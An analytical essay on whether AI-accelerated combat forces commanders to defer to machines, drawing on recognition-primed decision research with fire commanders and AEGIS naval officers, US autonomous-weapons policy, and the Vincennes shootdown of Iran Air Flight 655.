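# Fast expert judgment and AI-paced command: what recognition-primed decision research shows

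## The argument that speed forces commanders to defer to machines

Proponents of the argument from speed, which appears in military writing about artificial intelligence (AI), hold that AI will speed up combat until commanders have no time to judge for themselves, and that a commander who insists on judging will lose to an enemy who does not. If they are right, armed forces will struggle to keep their promise that commanders and operators will exercise judgment. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a paper comparing cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public, expects militaries to keep this requirement for the foreseeable future, even as they bring in AI to speed up targeting.

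Psychologists in the field of naturalistic decision making study how experienced people choose in real settings, under time pressure, uncertainty and high stakes. In their best-known account, the recognition-primed decision model, experts such as fire commanders recognise a familiar kind of situation and act within seconds, without comparing options. Whether these findings answer the argument from speed depends on which of its steps they address.

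### Tempo, the loop and the picture

Tempo is the pace at which a military force observes, decides and acts relative to its opponent. A staff that takes an hour to decide has a high tempo against an enemy who takes a day, but a very low one against an enemy who takes a minute.

The usual vocabulary comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and fighter pilot, who described each side in a fight as repeating four steps: observe, orient, decide and act (the OODA loop). A radar operator who observes a dot moving towards the ship, for example, orients by working out what it is from the airline timetable, the morning's intelligence and experience of earlier dots. Deciding and acting follow, and may take very little time. According to Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 1*, military thinkers have traditionally held that advantage comes from going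 round the loop more skilfully and more rapidly than the adversary. The argument from speed relies on the claim about rapidity. Johnson (2022), who criticises automating the loop, returns to Boyd's emphasis on orientation, which involves human perception, emotion and rules of thumb.

Commanders above the smallest units seldom see the enemy. They work from an operational picture, a display of forces, tracks (the plotted paths of individual detected objects) and assessments. AI decision support is software that uses machine learning to detect, classify, rank, summarise or recommend for a human who decides. According to *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), militaries have used decision support systems since the 1970s, at first as intricate decision trees that programmers filled with expert knowledge; machine learning lets developers have the system pick up patterns from large volumes of data.

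Some of this software can influence what commanders decide without recommending a course of action. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that fuses data from many sensors into one shared picture. A commander can therefore depend on a machine both for advice and for the picture they would use to check that advice.

### The premises

Put as a chain of steps, the argument runs:

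1. Commanders in AI-paced combat must decide in seconds.
2. Substantive judgment requires deliberation, meaning that the commander weighs the evidence and compares options.
3. Deliberation takes longer than seconds.
4. So a commander either deliberates and loses the race, or keeps up by deferring to the machine.

Few writers state this argument outright, and those who come closest each make only part of it. It comes from the "hyperwar" writing of about 2017. John Allen, a retired US Marine Corps general, and Amir Husain, founder of the AI company SparkCognition, gave the word its present sense in an essay for the U.S. Naval Institute (2017). They defined hyperwar as conflict in which "human decision making is almost entirely absent" from the OODA loop, so each cycle of the loop takes almost no time.

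They made the case with two stories about a guided-missile destroyer. In the first, set in 2018, a swarm of autonomous weapons cripples the ship because the sailors in its combat information centre cannot react to events that take "seconds or less". In the second, set in 2027, the ship has AI defences. Software repels a cyber attack within microseconds, infers that a physical attack will follow and sounds the alarm. The captain puts on a headset, checks a view of his weapons, finds everything green and launches a defensive swarm with a sweep of his hand. Afterwards he reflects that almost every step that needed a human had put the ship at risk. Both stories are fiction written to persuade, and they are not evidence about real combat. They do show the kind of command being proposed, in which the captain has seconds to act and still makes a decision, but has only the display to go on.

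Others have repeated the claim about seconds with less drama. Husain (2021), in an article for the US National Defense University's NDU Press, described hyperwar as automation that would "collapse the decision action loop". *Hyperwar*, an explainer from the American Security Project, a Washington think tank, discusses where humans fit among "decisions made in seconds, and battles waged in minutes". Annett, a research fellow at the National Defense University writing in her own name, argues in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* (2026) that the tempo of interaction across land, sea, air, space and cyber "exceeds the limits of unaided human cognition". The Air Force Times reported in July 2026 that Pentagon leaders increasingly argue that the force that senses, decides and acts faster will win, and that they are putting billions of dollars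 into a programme to join up sensors, networks and AI for that purpose.

US Central Command claimed that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their campaign against Iran in early 2026, a pace that AI-assisted systems helped them reach, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*. That averages at least one target every 86 seconds. But this is the rate for the whole force, so it doesn't show how long any one officer had for any one strike. Many staffs working in parallel could reach it, some of them on targets they had chosen long before. The premise that commanders have only seconds to decide is most plausible for a crew defending a ship against missiles, and it needs separate evidence for a planned strike.

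To support the premise that judgment needs deliberation, Allen and Husain cited Daniel Kahneman on judges who decide appeals wrongly when their blood sugar is low. They concluded that "tired brains cannot carefully deliberate" and fall back on instinctive "fast thinking", and so probably make errors. The example concerns fatigue rather than having only four seconds to decide. It supports the premise only if we also assume that fast thinking is a poor substitute for judgment no matter who does it.

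The dilemma that closes the argument also has supporters, though they tend to state only half of it. Murray and his co-authors warn that a deliberately slower decision process "risks inaction", because the moment for acting may pass first. But they are writing about contests over beliefs and information, where that moment may last much longer than a few seconds, and in the same passage they warn against acting on a single snapshot of a situation that has since changed.

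Pete Hegseth, head of the US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025), told his senior staff in a memorandum that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). He meant the speed of adoption, and he wanted new commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. The memorandum also orders work on AI agents for battle management and decision support, up to the execution of strikes, but Hegseth did not write that commanders must decide in seconds. He did rank the risks, however, and the argument from speed needs a similar ranking. Without the view that losing the race is worse than trusting an imperfect machine, a commander has no basis for choosing between the two risks.

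Annett accepts that the tempo can be too fast for the unaided mind, but does not conclude that commanders must defer to machines. She wants command systems in which human authority shifts with tempo and the risk of escalation. Humans could approve each action, supervise with the power to intervene, or shape the goals and thresholds within which the machine works. On that view, a commander can exercise judgment before the fight by deciding what a system may attack, where and for how long.

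### A strong form and a weak form

People who say that speed leaves no room for judgment may be making a strong claim or a weak one. The strong claim is that nobody can judge at all in the time available, so any human approval is a formality. The weak claim is that the less time people have, the more often they will go along with the machine.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of how large language models choose in military scenarios, makes the weak form of the argument. It says that high workload, time pressure and high stakes amplify automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice even when other available information contradicts it, and that decision support risks "de facto deference" by leaving operators less opportunity to question its output. *Stop Saying "AI"* adds that the way a system frames information can undermine careful judgment even without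 time pressure.

A well-documented group of people who judge soundly in seconds would be enough to refute the strong form of the argument. It would not refute the weak form, which allows for exceptions and concerns how often people defer, how much more often they do so when hurried, and whether training or design can change the rate. A rule that a human must approve each strike would provide no real check if the strong form were true, whereas under the weak form the rule can fail, and commanders can ask how to make it fail less often.

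### Substantive judgment and deference

A substantive judgment is a decision that a person makes on their own grounds and would have made differently if the relevant facts had been different. A person defers to a machine when they act on its output without grounds of their own that could have led them to reject it.

Suppose a system marks a vehicle as a rocket launcher and recommends a strike. One officer looks at a live drone feed, sees launch tubes on the vehicle and approves within four seconds. She would have refused if the feed had shown a lorry loaded with pipes. Another officer approves just as quickly because the system is usually right. Both give the same order, but only the first officer has used her own judgment about the target. Agreeing with a machine is therefore not in itself deference. Deference is not always a mistake either, since the system may well be more accurate than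 the officer, but an officer who defers cannot catch its errors. An officer who rejected every recommendation on principle would not be exercising judgment either, because the facts would make no difference to his decision.

Neither definition mentions time, so how long a substantive judgment takes, and for whom, has to be found by observation. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* instead builds time into the concept, describing meaningful human deliberation as a capacity to assess and compare the machine's proposed courses of action "with sufficient time". If judgment is defined as deliberation of that kind, the premise that judgment needs deliberation is true by definition, and no study of fast experts could refute it. But then it no longer follows that speed forces commanders to defer, because a person who has not deliberated in this sense may still have had grounds for refusing,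 and such a person has not deferred.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

US policy on autonomous weapons has a similar but more loosely worded requirement. Under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites a 2018 US government paper in which "appropriate" is a flexible term, because the right level can vary with the weapon, the kind of warfare, the circumstances and even the function within one weapon. Human judgment means human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require manual control. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the Pentagon had kept the phrase from its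 2012 policy and missed a chance to clarify it.

The phrase concerns how much judgment people exercise, whereas the definition above concerns what kind. A captain who decides, for her own reasons, to switch on an automatic defence in a particular stretch of sea has made a substantive judgment about the use of force, although she makes none about any single shot. The directive allows for this. It requires senior officials to approve some weapons before development and again before fielding, but it exempts operator-supervised systems that defend ships and bases against "time-critical or saturation attacks" by engaging materiel targets, such as incoming missiles. So where the premise about seconds is most plausible, US policy already puts much of the judgment before the attack and leaves an operator to supervise.

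The directive does not apply to autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", so on its face it excludes decision-support software that ranks targets or draws the operational picture but leaves the firing to people. The phrase that Americans most often quote on human judgment therefore does not directly cover the tools that commanders will defer to, according to the argument from speed. The wording may also change, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), of 5 June, gave the Secretary of War 90 days to issue an updated directive. In the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, as Hepworth and his co-authors note, the experts now use "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a phrase at least as open to interpretation.

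### Where research on fast experts bears on the argument

Studies of experts who decide in seconds bear on one premise of the argument, that substantive judgment requires deliberation. They do not measure how fast missiles arrive or how long a headquarters has to approve a target, so they do not test the premise that commanders have only seconds. They also do not dispute that deliberation is slow. A fire commander's ability to act without comparing options needs explaining largely because comparing them takes time. The findings apply to decisions made in seconds, not to the microseconds of the 2027 story's cyber attack, when no human can recognise anything and any judgment has to come earlier.

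A fast and successful decision is not yet a counterexample to the premise, because the person may have been lucky, or may have been following someone else's lead. Three questions separate the cases:

1. Did the person have information of their own? Without it there are no independent grounds, and "would have decided otherwise" shrinks to "would have decided otherwise if the machine had shown something else". Directive 3000.09 requires weapon interfaces to give operators clear feedback on the status of the system, which is information about the machine. Information about the target is a separate need.
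2. Could they have rejected the option? This takes some time, a working means of saying no, and the authority to use it. The directive asks for clear procedures to activate and deactivate a system's functions, which covers the means.
3. Were they skilled at this task? Rank and years of service do not settle it. The directive calls for trained operators, and training on a system can teach an officer what the software does without teaching her to tell a rocket launcher from a lorry full of pipes.

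## What studies of fire commanders found

In 1985 the US Army Research Institute paid Klein Associates, a small psychology firm in Ohio, to find out how highly skilled people decide when they have almost no time. The institute was developing automated decision aids for headquarters staffs. The firm's researchers chose to study the officers who command at fires, because a wrong or late order can kill people and the officers get a lot of practice.

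Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) expected a commander at a fire to narrow the choice to two options and compare them, since he could hardly list and score every possible action. They reported in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* that they had thought this hypothesis radical, but it turned out to be too conservative, because the officers considered only one option most of the time.

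### The interviews

The study included 26 officers from seven fire departments: 16 chiefs, 4 captains and 6 lieutenants. They averaged 23 years of firefighting experience, and all had at least 12. The researchers tried riding along to fires, but serious ones were too rare to justify keeping observers on call, so they relied on interviews.

Each interview lasted about two hours and usually dealt with one incident that had tested the officer as a commander. The officer first told the story without interruption. The interviewers then built a timeline and went back over it, asking what he had been trying to achieve at each point, what he knew and how he knew it, what else he had considered, and how a less experienced officer might have gone wrong. They first steered him towards explaining his decisions by calculation or comparison, and looked for other explanations only when he could not give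 one of that kind. This makes it harder to argue that they led the officers to their answers.

The interviews covered 32 incidents: 29 fires, two rescues and a gas leak. In these, Klein and colleagues identified 156 decision points, moments when the officer could have done something else. They then sorted them by how the officer had chosen what to do.

### How the officers decided

Officers took less than a minute at 122 of the 156 decision points (78%), and many said they had taken less than thirty seconds. At 127 points (81%), the officer recognised a familiar kind of situation, which Klein and colleagues called a "prototype", and did what it called for. Most of these officers had been to so many house fires that the individual ones had merged in memory, and a particular earlier incident came to mind in only three of the 127 cases. In one of these, a chief saw a billboard above a burning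 apartment building, remembered another that had fallen, and ordered the crowd to move back.

| How the officer decided | Decision points | Of these, under a minute | Of these, at the pumping-station fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised a familiar kind of situation | 127 | 114 | 10 |
| Compared options | 18 | 5 | 8 |
| Had to construct an option | 11 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 156 | 122 | 22 |

The last column covers one week-long fire at an oil pumping station. The researchers counted it as three incidents, and its commanders had never seen anything like it.

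Officers compared options at under 12% of the decision points. When they did, they considered the two or so options already in front of them and chose on one criterion, such as safety or time. One officer had to get a man into an attic after the stairs had burned away. He could send the man up what remained of the stairway or bring in a ladder, and he chose the ladder because it was safer. Five of the 18 comparisons took less than a minute. The argument from speed relies on the premise that deliberation takes longer than seconds, which holds for a full weighing of options but may not hold for a choice between two actions on one criterion.

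An ordinary house fire bears on the more important claim, that substantive judgment requires deliberation. The officer sent a crew with a hose in through the house. He had not thought of breaking the back windows and spraying from there, which might have been faster. When the interviewers raised this option, he explained that water from the back would drive the fire further into the house. He added that it could be the right method if nobody was inside, if the house was not worth saving, or if fighting the fire from inside would endanger neighbouring buildings. He had not compared options, yet he could name the facts that would have changed his decision, which is the test of a substantive judgment. However, he gave these reasons afterwards, when a researcher asked for them, so they may not have guided him at the time.

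Klein (1995), in *Naturalistic Decision Making and Wildland Firefighting*, recalled that the officers told him they never made decisions and simply followed procedures. However, the procedures were of little use without the skill to apply them. Anyone can learn the rule "Get out if the roof is about to collapse," but it is hard to know when the roof is about to collapse.

### The recognition-primed decision model

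Klein and colleagues based the recognition-primed decision model on these accounts. In the model, a commander arriving at a fire first notices cues: the colour and amount of the smoke, the location of the flames, the building's materials, the wind, and any sign of people inside. An experienced commander recognises the combination as a familiar kind of situation.

When a commander recognises the situation, he knows which goals make sense, such as whether to put the fire out or to give the building up and search for people. He also knows which cues to keep watching and what to expect next, and a typical action comes to mind. According to *Recognition-Primed Decision Model*, a page on Gary Klein's website, the model's most critical assertion is that experience lets people generate a plausible option as the first one they consider.

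Expectancies let a commander find out that he is wrong. At a fire in a plastics factory, one officer aimed his hoses at the smoke at the front of the building. He expected the smoke to turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds if the water was reaching the burning material. It did not, and he concluded that the fire was further inside.

If the match is good, the commander acts. If something about the situation is unusual, he first checks the action by mental simulation, imagining it being carried out and looking for what might go wrong. One rescue officer came to a crashed car whose driver was trapped behind jammed doors. The other firefighters were shouting for the jaws of life, a hydraulic tool for prying metal apart, but the officer noticed that the car's roof supports had been severed and thought of lifting the man out through the top. He spent a few seconds imagining how he would move him,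 at what angle, and where the board for his back would go, and ran through it at least twice before giving the order. The rescue worked, though he had not foreseen that the man's legs would be wedged under the dashboard.

After the check, the commander carries out the action, changes it to get round the difficulty, or rejects it and checks the next most typical action in the same way. He never compares two actions to see which is better. Like the chess grandmasters in earlier research, who picked a favourite move and explored it in depth, he asks whether the action he is considering will work. He therefore settles for the first action that is good enough, which may not be the best one available.

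This order of work suits people under time pressure. A commander who starts with one plausible action has something to act on immediately and can use any remaining time to improve it, whereas someone who compares options has to finish the comparison before acting.

In his 1995 talk Klein described the model in three variants:

1. **Simple match.** The commander recognises the situation, knows what to do and does it.
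2. **Diagnosis.** What happens violates his expectancies, or the evidence does not fit his account of the situation. He builds a new account that does fit, and still compares no options.
3. **Evaluation of the action.** He understands the situation but is unsure of the action, so he plays it out in his head, and then uses, modifies or discards it.

*Distributed Decision Making in Wildland Firefighting* (Taynor, Klein and Thordsen, 1990) included an earlier diagram that divided the variants differently. In that diagram, the commander always recognised the situation at once, and the variants differed in whether he simply acted, checked his action first, or considered several actions one at a time. The 1995 version also covers commanders who have difficulty working out what is going on.

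### The basement fire and the overpass

A captain led a crew into the ground floor of a house to put out what looked like a routine fire. They sprayed the flames towards the back twice, but the water had little effect. The room was also unusually hot and quiet. The captain did not know what was happening, but he ordered his men out, and soon afterwards the floor fell in. The main fire had been in the basement.

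The commander did not recognise the situation correctly, and he never worked out where the fire was while he was inside. But he knew how heat, noise and water go together in an ordinary house fire, and what he observed in this room did not fit that pattern. Klein and colleagues concluded that this mismatch was the cue. The commander could feel the heat and notice the quiet because he habitually left the ear flaps of his mask open.

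The captain was describing a fire from ten years earlier, and the 1988 report contains two versions of it. In the main text, the floor collapses within a minute of the crew leaving. In the appendix, the captain stays behind after his men leave because he believes one of them is missing, and he jumps out of a window as the floor of the next room gives way. In the main text he also credits a "sixth sense", a phrase that appears in the appendix in the account of a different captain, who pulled his crew out of a dance hall minutes before its floor collapsed. The heat, the quiet and the order to leave, which the model depends on, are the same in both versions.

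The overpass rescue shows the third variant and how it can fail. A woman had fallen from a highway overpass and was lying semi-conscious, face down, across the metal bars supporting a road sign. Two firefighters had climbed out and were holding on to her. The lieutenant in charge had to find a way to secure her before she slipped.

- The standard device was a Kingsley harness, which fastens from the front. He imagined turning her over to put it on and saw that this would endanger her and his men. Fastening it from behind would have strained her back badly, as tests confirmed the next day. He rejected it.
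- The next was a Howd strap, a looped strap that also goes on from the front. He rejected it for the same reasons.
- He then tried to think of another way of using the Howd strap, but found nothing simple enough to talk his crew through.
- Finally he thought of a ladder belt, which firefighters wear to clip themselves to their ladders. It could go on from behind and had a single buckle. He ordered it brought out.

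All this happened less than a minute after he arrived. But ladder belts are made to fit over a firefighter's heavy coat, and the woman was slim. When she started to roll off the bar, she slid through the belt. She survived because another crew had raised a ladder beneath her and caught her. Tying a rope to her wrists would have been simpler and would have worked, but ropes had dropped out of use as rescue equipment, and the lieutenant thought of this only afterwards.

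His decision was a judgment of his own. He rejected three options for reasons he could state, and one of those reasons held up when tested. But the decision was poor, because he had mentally simulated how to fasten the belt and not whether it would hold her. He considered options one at a time and stopped at the first that seemed workable. Carefully comparing all four would not have led him to the rope either, because people can compare only the options they have thought of.

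### Weaknesses of the evidence

Klein and colleagues said that their interviews had let them generate hypotheses, and they did not offer the interviews as firm evidence for the model. There are several reasons to agree with that assessment.

The data come from officers' memories of incidents, more than half of them less than a year old but four more than five years old. The officers were also reporting on their own thinking, and the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson had argued in 1977 that people often cannot say accurately what influenced them. Klein and colleagues replied that they had asked officers to re-create what they saw, heard and thought at a given moment, rather than simply asking why they acted. They also pointed out that officers firmly rejected alternatives the interviewers suggested. That is a fair answer to the worry that the officers were being agreeable, but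 an officer could still have weighed an alternative for a second or two and then forgotten it.

The coding is loose. Coding each incident took three to seven hours, and the researchers did not measure whether two coders working separately would classify the same decision the same way. Instead, team members read and criticised each other's work. Some of the published figures also disagree. The tables list 18 points at which officers compared options, but the discussion gives 16. The text puts the share of deliberated decisions at the pumping station at roughly 59%, but the tables show 8 out of 22, or 36%. Errors of this size do not threaten the main result, because the share of recognised situations would fall below half only if coders had misread about 50 of the 127.

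The way the researchers identified decision points is a bigger problem. Officers seldom saw themselves as having a choice, so the researchers had to infer where the choices were. If an officer could not think of an alternative, the interviewers asked what a novice might have been foolish enough to do, and sometimes they proposed an option themselves. They counted every point found this way among the 156 as one where the officer had not compared options. In the discussion, Klein and colleagues count only 28 points at which the officer had identified more than one option, and at 16 of those he compared them. So the 12% figure mainly reflects how seldom officers thought of a second option, since they often compared options when they had more than one.

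The times are estimates. If an officer said he had acted "immediately", the researchers recorded less than a minute. They also admitted that they had timed only the choice of action and not the work of understanding the situation, which in many cases was the most important part of the decision. An officer who walks round a building for three minutes and then gives an order in five seconds appears in the data as a fast decision-maker, although the three minutes also count in any argument about speed.

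Nobody tested whether the decisions were right. Klein and colleagues wanted to know how officers decided, though they noted some errors of judgment. In one case, a captain found a fire in the laundry chute of a four-storey apartment building, with no smoke showing at the front. He judged that he could contain it and sent a hose crew in above the flames. The fire had already spread higher than that crew, and it was ahead of the next crews too. He switched to getting people out when he saw flames at the top of the front stairwell, about seven minutes after reporting a working fire. In the retelling in *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993), the crews got all the occupants out but lost the building.

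Klein later went through a database of decisions and found 25 labelled as poor. Lack of experience was by far the most common reason. A smaller number were due to a lack of timely information. In the rest, the decision-maker had all the evidence but explained away each clue and stuck to the mistaken belief. These last cases show that a failed expectancy helps only if the decision-maker takes it seriously. Klein did not say how many good decisions the database contained, so an error rate can't be calculated from these 25 cases.

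### Officers with less experience

The pumping-station fire shows what happened when commanders faced a situation they did not recognise. In the middle of winter, an oil tank ruptured and caught fire, sending up a wall of flame more than 50 feet high. Crews came from six small towns, and none of them had ever seen anything like it. The site had no water and very little foam, and at first nobody was clearly in command. The chiefs argued for two days over what to do and took the third day off to plan. One of them said, "our heads were like stone." The fire burned for a week. The crews succeeded largely because they brought in consultants who had fought fires of that size and saw immediately what to do.

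All nine decisions in the study that took more than five minutes came from this fire. It doesn't offer a clean comparison between people with and without experience, because the chiefs also had days to decide and decided in groups. Klein and colleagues suspected that some of the deliberation came from working as a group.

In a 1987 follow-up study designed to compare experts with novices, Calderwood, Beth Crandall and Klein interviewed 12 expert and 12 novice fire commanders about 104 decision points. The novices were also commanders but had much less experience. They deliberated over options more than the experts did and relied less on recognition. Across both groups, officers compared options at 18% of the points, according to the study's abstract, although Taynor and colleagues later summarised the result as under 12.5%. Officers also spent more of their deliberation on what kind of situation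 they were facing than on what to do about it. The sample is small, and the method has the same weaknesses as before. The study supports the claim that recognition comes with experience, but it does not show that the experts made better decisions.

Taynor, Klein and Marvin Thordsen then observed and interviewed 17 senior commanders who were directing thousands of firefighters at a large forest fire, and analysed 110 decision points. These commanders could not see most of the fire and depended on reports from other people, whereas urban commanders could feel the heat for themselves. The researchers expected them to deliberate more than urban commanders, because they had more time and had to coordinate with many more people. The commanders still used recognition for most decisions, especially about firefighting itself. They mostly compared options when the question was organisational, such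 as negotiating for resources.

So a commander can recognise situations from second-hand information, at least in these conditions. The commanders were very experienced, had trained and worked together, and got their reports from people in their own and other organisations. Recognition might not work as well from information that a machine had selected.

In their first report, Klein and colleagues predicted that people under time pressure would either ignore decision aids that offered them options or perform worse with them, but that aids that improved their understanding of the situation would help. They had not tested this prediction. AI decision support now includes both kinds of aid.

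### How often the decisions came

Each decision was fast, but there were few of them. Incidents had about five decision points each, ranging from one to ten, and the median time to contain a fire was two hours. That is roughly one decision every 24 minutes, counting only those the researchers thought worth analysing.

Decisions sometimes came in bursts faster than the average. At one apartment fire, an acting district chief called for special equipment and then a second alarm within six minutes of the first alarm. Eight minutes after the second alarm there was an explosion, and he called a third and ordered everybody out of the building. Klein and colleagues also left trivial decisions out of their count. Even so, no officer in the study had to make one life-or-death decision a minute for hours. The study supports the claim that an expert can judge in seconds, but the interviews cannot show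 whether the same expert can do it forty times in a row with no time in between to walk round the building.

### Recordings from commanders' helmets

One way around the problem of memory is to watch commanders at work. Cohen-Hatton, Butler and Honey (2015) did this with 23 incident commanders from six UK fire and rescue services in *An investigation of operational decision making in situ*. Two of the researchers, both fire officers, stayed at the stations for days at a time, and the commanders wore head-mounted cameras from the moment of the alert. The cameras recorded 33 incidents, including house fires, road crashes and storm damage. Within 24 hours, each commander watched the footage and described what they had been thinking.

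The UK's national guidance told commanders to assess the situation, then form a plan, then carry it out. The researchers coded the footage into those three activities and counted how often each one followed another. Commanders usually went straight from assessment to action, doing so 78% of the time on average when the researchers counted only each commander's first recorded incident. In 27 of the 33 incidents, the first move after assessing was to act. A typical incident contained about 41 spells of assessment, 17 of action and between five and six of planning. The pattern was much the same whether or not the incident was urgent, so time pressure does not seem to explain why commanders skipped planning.

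This is better evidence than the 1985 interviews because the researchers saw the behaviour themselves and did not have to invent decision points. They also measured agreement between the two coders, who matched on more than 95% of the sequences, although they checked only three excerpts.

The recordings fit the model's main claim, that experienced commanders go from reading a situation to acting on it without comparing options. They fit less well with the rest of the model, in which recognition brings expectations about what will happen next and commanders mentally simulate actions they doubt. Cohen-Hatton and colleagues found that commanders seldom showed signs of anticipating what would happen next. They may have done so silently, in a second or two that left no trace on the video, and not mentioned it afterwards. The researchers also raise the possibility that repetition had simply linked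 the cues to actions, as in a habit.

The difference affects how far such decisions can be relied on. A commander acting from habit still responds to cues and would act differently if he saw something else. But the captain over the basement fire got out because he expected the water to cool the room and it did not. An officer who acts on a cue without expecting anything in particular has no such warning when the cue is misleading.

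The link with experience is also weaker than the model implies. Time in the role was almost unrelated to how often a commander went straight from assessment to action (the correlation was −0.04). The researchers warn against reading much into this, because nearly all the commanders did it most of the time. Longer-serving commanders were more likely to act on a plan once they had made it, rather than go back for more information. That correlation was 0.38 overall and 0.90 in the only 11 urgent, high-risk incidents. As in the 1985 study, nobody assessed whether the decisions were good.

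The two teams drew nearly opposite lessons for training. Klein and colleagues thought that teaching people to generate and evaluate several options could be counterproductive if they would later have to decide under time pressure. They suggested training people to notice fine differences between situations. In *Goal-Oriented Training Affects Decision-Making Processes in Virtual and Simulated Fire and Rescue*, Cohen-Hatton and Honey tested a course designed to restore explicit planning to commanders' decision-making, partly so that commanders could explain their goals more clearly to their crews.

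## Studies of naval and army officers, and the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655

Fire commanders can usually see the burning building when they make decisions, but the officers who defend a warship against aircraft work in a closed room inside the ship, the combat information centre. They follow an approaching aircraft through a symbol on a screen, the figures beside it, and their colleagues' reports over headsets. Among the experts in the early research, these officers work most like commanders who rely on an operational picture that software assembles.

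Most of the naval research concerns cruisers with AEGIS, a US Navy system that links radar, computers and missiles so that a ship can track and engage many aircraft at once. The captain and the tactical action officer, who directs the fighting on the captain's behalf, make the main decisions. *Decision Making Evaluation Facility for Tactical Teams* (Hutchins and Duffy, 1992) lists four others who give them information: an anti-air warfare coordinator, a tactical information coordinator, an identification supervisor, and an electronic warfare supervisor, who reads the radar signals other craft give off.

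### Working out what an aircraft is

Kaempf, Miller and Wolf (1993), in *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center*, interviewed 31 experienced AEGIS personnel about real incidents. They asked about one event at a time, much as Klein's team had done with fire officers. The interviews produced 14 incidents containing 183 decisions. In 103 of these, the officers were deciding what was going on rather than what to do about it. When they chose an action, 95% of the options came to them by recognition, and they compared options in only 5% of these decisions.

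The second result closely matches the fire study. The first also includes decisions about what the situation was, which made up more than half of the decisions on the cruisers. *Naturalistic Decision Making* (Klein, 1993), a report for system designers, describes this assessment as the most important decision, because the action is usually obvious once the officer understands the situation.

*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports an analysis of the AEGIS interviews in which 87% of the information that officers handled when assessing situations went into feature matching and 12% into story building.

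In feature matching, an officer compares what he knows about an aircraft with the kinds of aircraft he has met before. For example, an unidentified aircraft that takes off from a coastal airfield, flies towards the ship, climbs steadily past 20,000 feet along an air route and transmits a civilian code matches an airliner. The officer may class it as one without noticing that he has made a decision. Other cases are harder. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) reports that officers generally see little threat in an aircraft above 20,000 feet and more in one below 10,000, but many aircraft fly in between. The pilot of a low aircraft may slow down to aim better or for an innocent reason. An officer with complete data would use about twelve such features, and two or three are seldom enough to judge an aircraft. Changes in the features over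 time tell him more than their values at any one moment.

Officers build stories when the features conflict or some are missing. Suppose the aircraft is at 15,000 feet, still approaching, and does not answer radio warnings. The pilot may be attacking, trying to harass the ship, or flying without equipment that can receive the warnings. For each possibility, the officer imagines the events that would have led to what he sees, then judges which story is most coherent.

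Klein retells a 1988 incident that shows story building under pressure. An AEGIS cruiser was escorting an unarmed flagship through the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War. Two Iranian F-4 fighters took off and began circling the end of their runway, and each circle brought them closer to the ships. They switched on their search radars. Then the lead aircraft locked on to one of the two ships with its fire-control radar, a step pilots take before firing. The cruiser's captain would have been justified in shooting.

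He tried to imagine that the pilots meant to attack, but could not construct a plausible story. He thought attackers would not fly around in plain view or leave their radars on when circling away from the ship. The Iranians were also having trouble maintaining those radars and normally used them as little as possible. Harassment explained everything he saw. He broke the radar locks and sent warnings, but he told his crew to watch for a sudden turn away, which would suggest that a fighter had fired, and set a minimum range at which he would engage. The officer in charge of electronic warfare considered firing chaff, a cloud of material that confuses a missile's radar. He imagined the result, realized it might send a missile past the cruiser and into the flagship, and decided against it. The fighters eventually left.

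The captain never saw the aircraft, but he still made a substantive judgment. He had his own grounds and had decided in advance which facts would make him fire. One of his best grounds, the state of Iranian radar maintenance, was not on the screen. Miller, Wolf, Thordsen and Klein studied seven cases in which AEGIS officers had to judge an aircraft's intent. The officers similarly combined the aircraft's course, its range and whether it was getting closer with intelligence reports and recent hostilities in the area.

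The AEGIS interviews share the weaknesses of the fire interviews, since they depend on memory and cover only 14 incidents. Two of the figures also look more impressive than they are. Kaempf and colleagues assigned all 103 assessments to feature matching or story building, but two categories that cover every case so easily are hard to contradict with evidence. The high share of recognised actions may partly reflect how little choice the officers had. Morrison and colleagues say that the officers chose 94% of actions by recognising which tactics applied under the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when a ship may warn, threaten or fire. An officer who knows those rules well has no options to compare, and his judgment lies mainly in deciding what kind of situation he is in.

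### Seven minutes on the *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988 the crew of the AEGIS cruiser *Vincennes* got that decision wrong and shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reconstructed the events from the ship's recorded data and the crew's testimony.

- **Before take-off.** The *Vincennes* was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. The crew knew that Iran had moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners also used.
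- **10:17.** Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas 27 minutes late. Its route passed over the ship.
- **The next few minutes.** The identification supervisor picked up a military identification code and linked it to the aircraft. He looked for the flight in an airline timetable and missed it. The crew began to call the aircraft an F-14. The ship sent radio warnings, most of them on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive, and got no answer. One officer said that it might be a commercial flight, and the captain, Will Rogers, acknowledged him.
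- **The last minute or so.** Crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship and speeding up.
- **10:24.** Rogers ordered two missiles fired, and they hit the airliner.

The recorded data showed that the aircraft had climbed the whole time and was transmitting a civilian code. The military code probably came from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because the supervisor's equipment was still set to query that spot after the airliner had moved on. The inquiry concluded that AEGIS had worked as designed and that people had made errors in reading and passing on its data.

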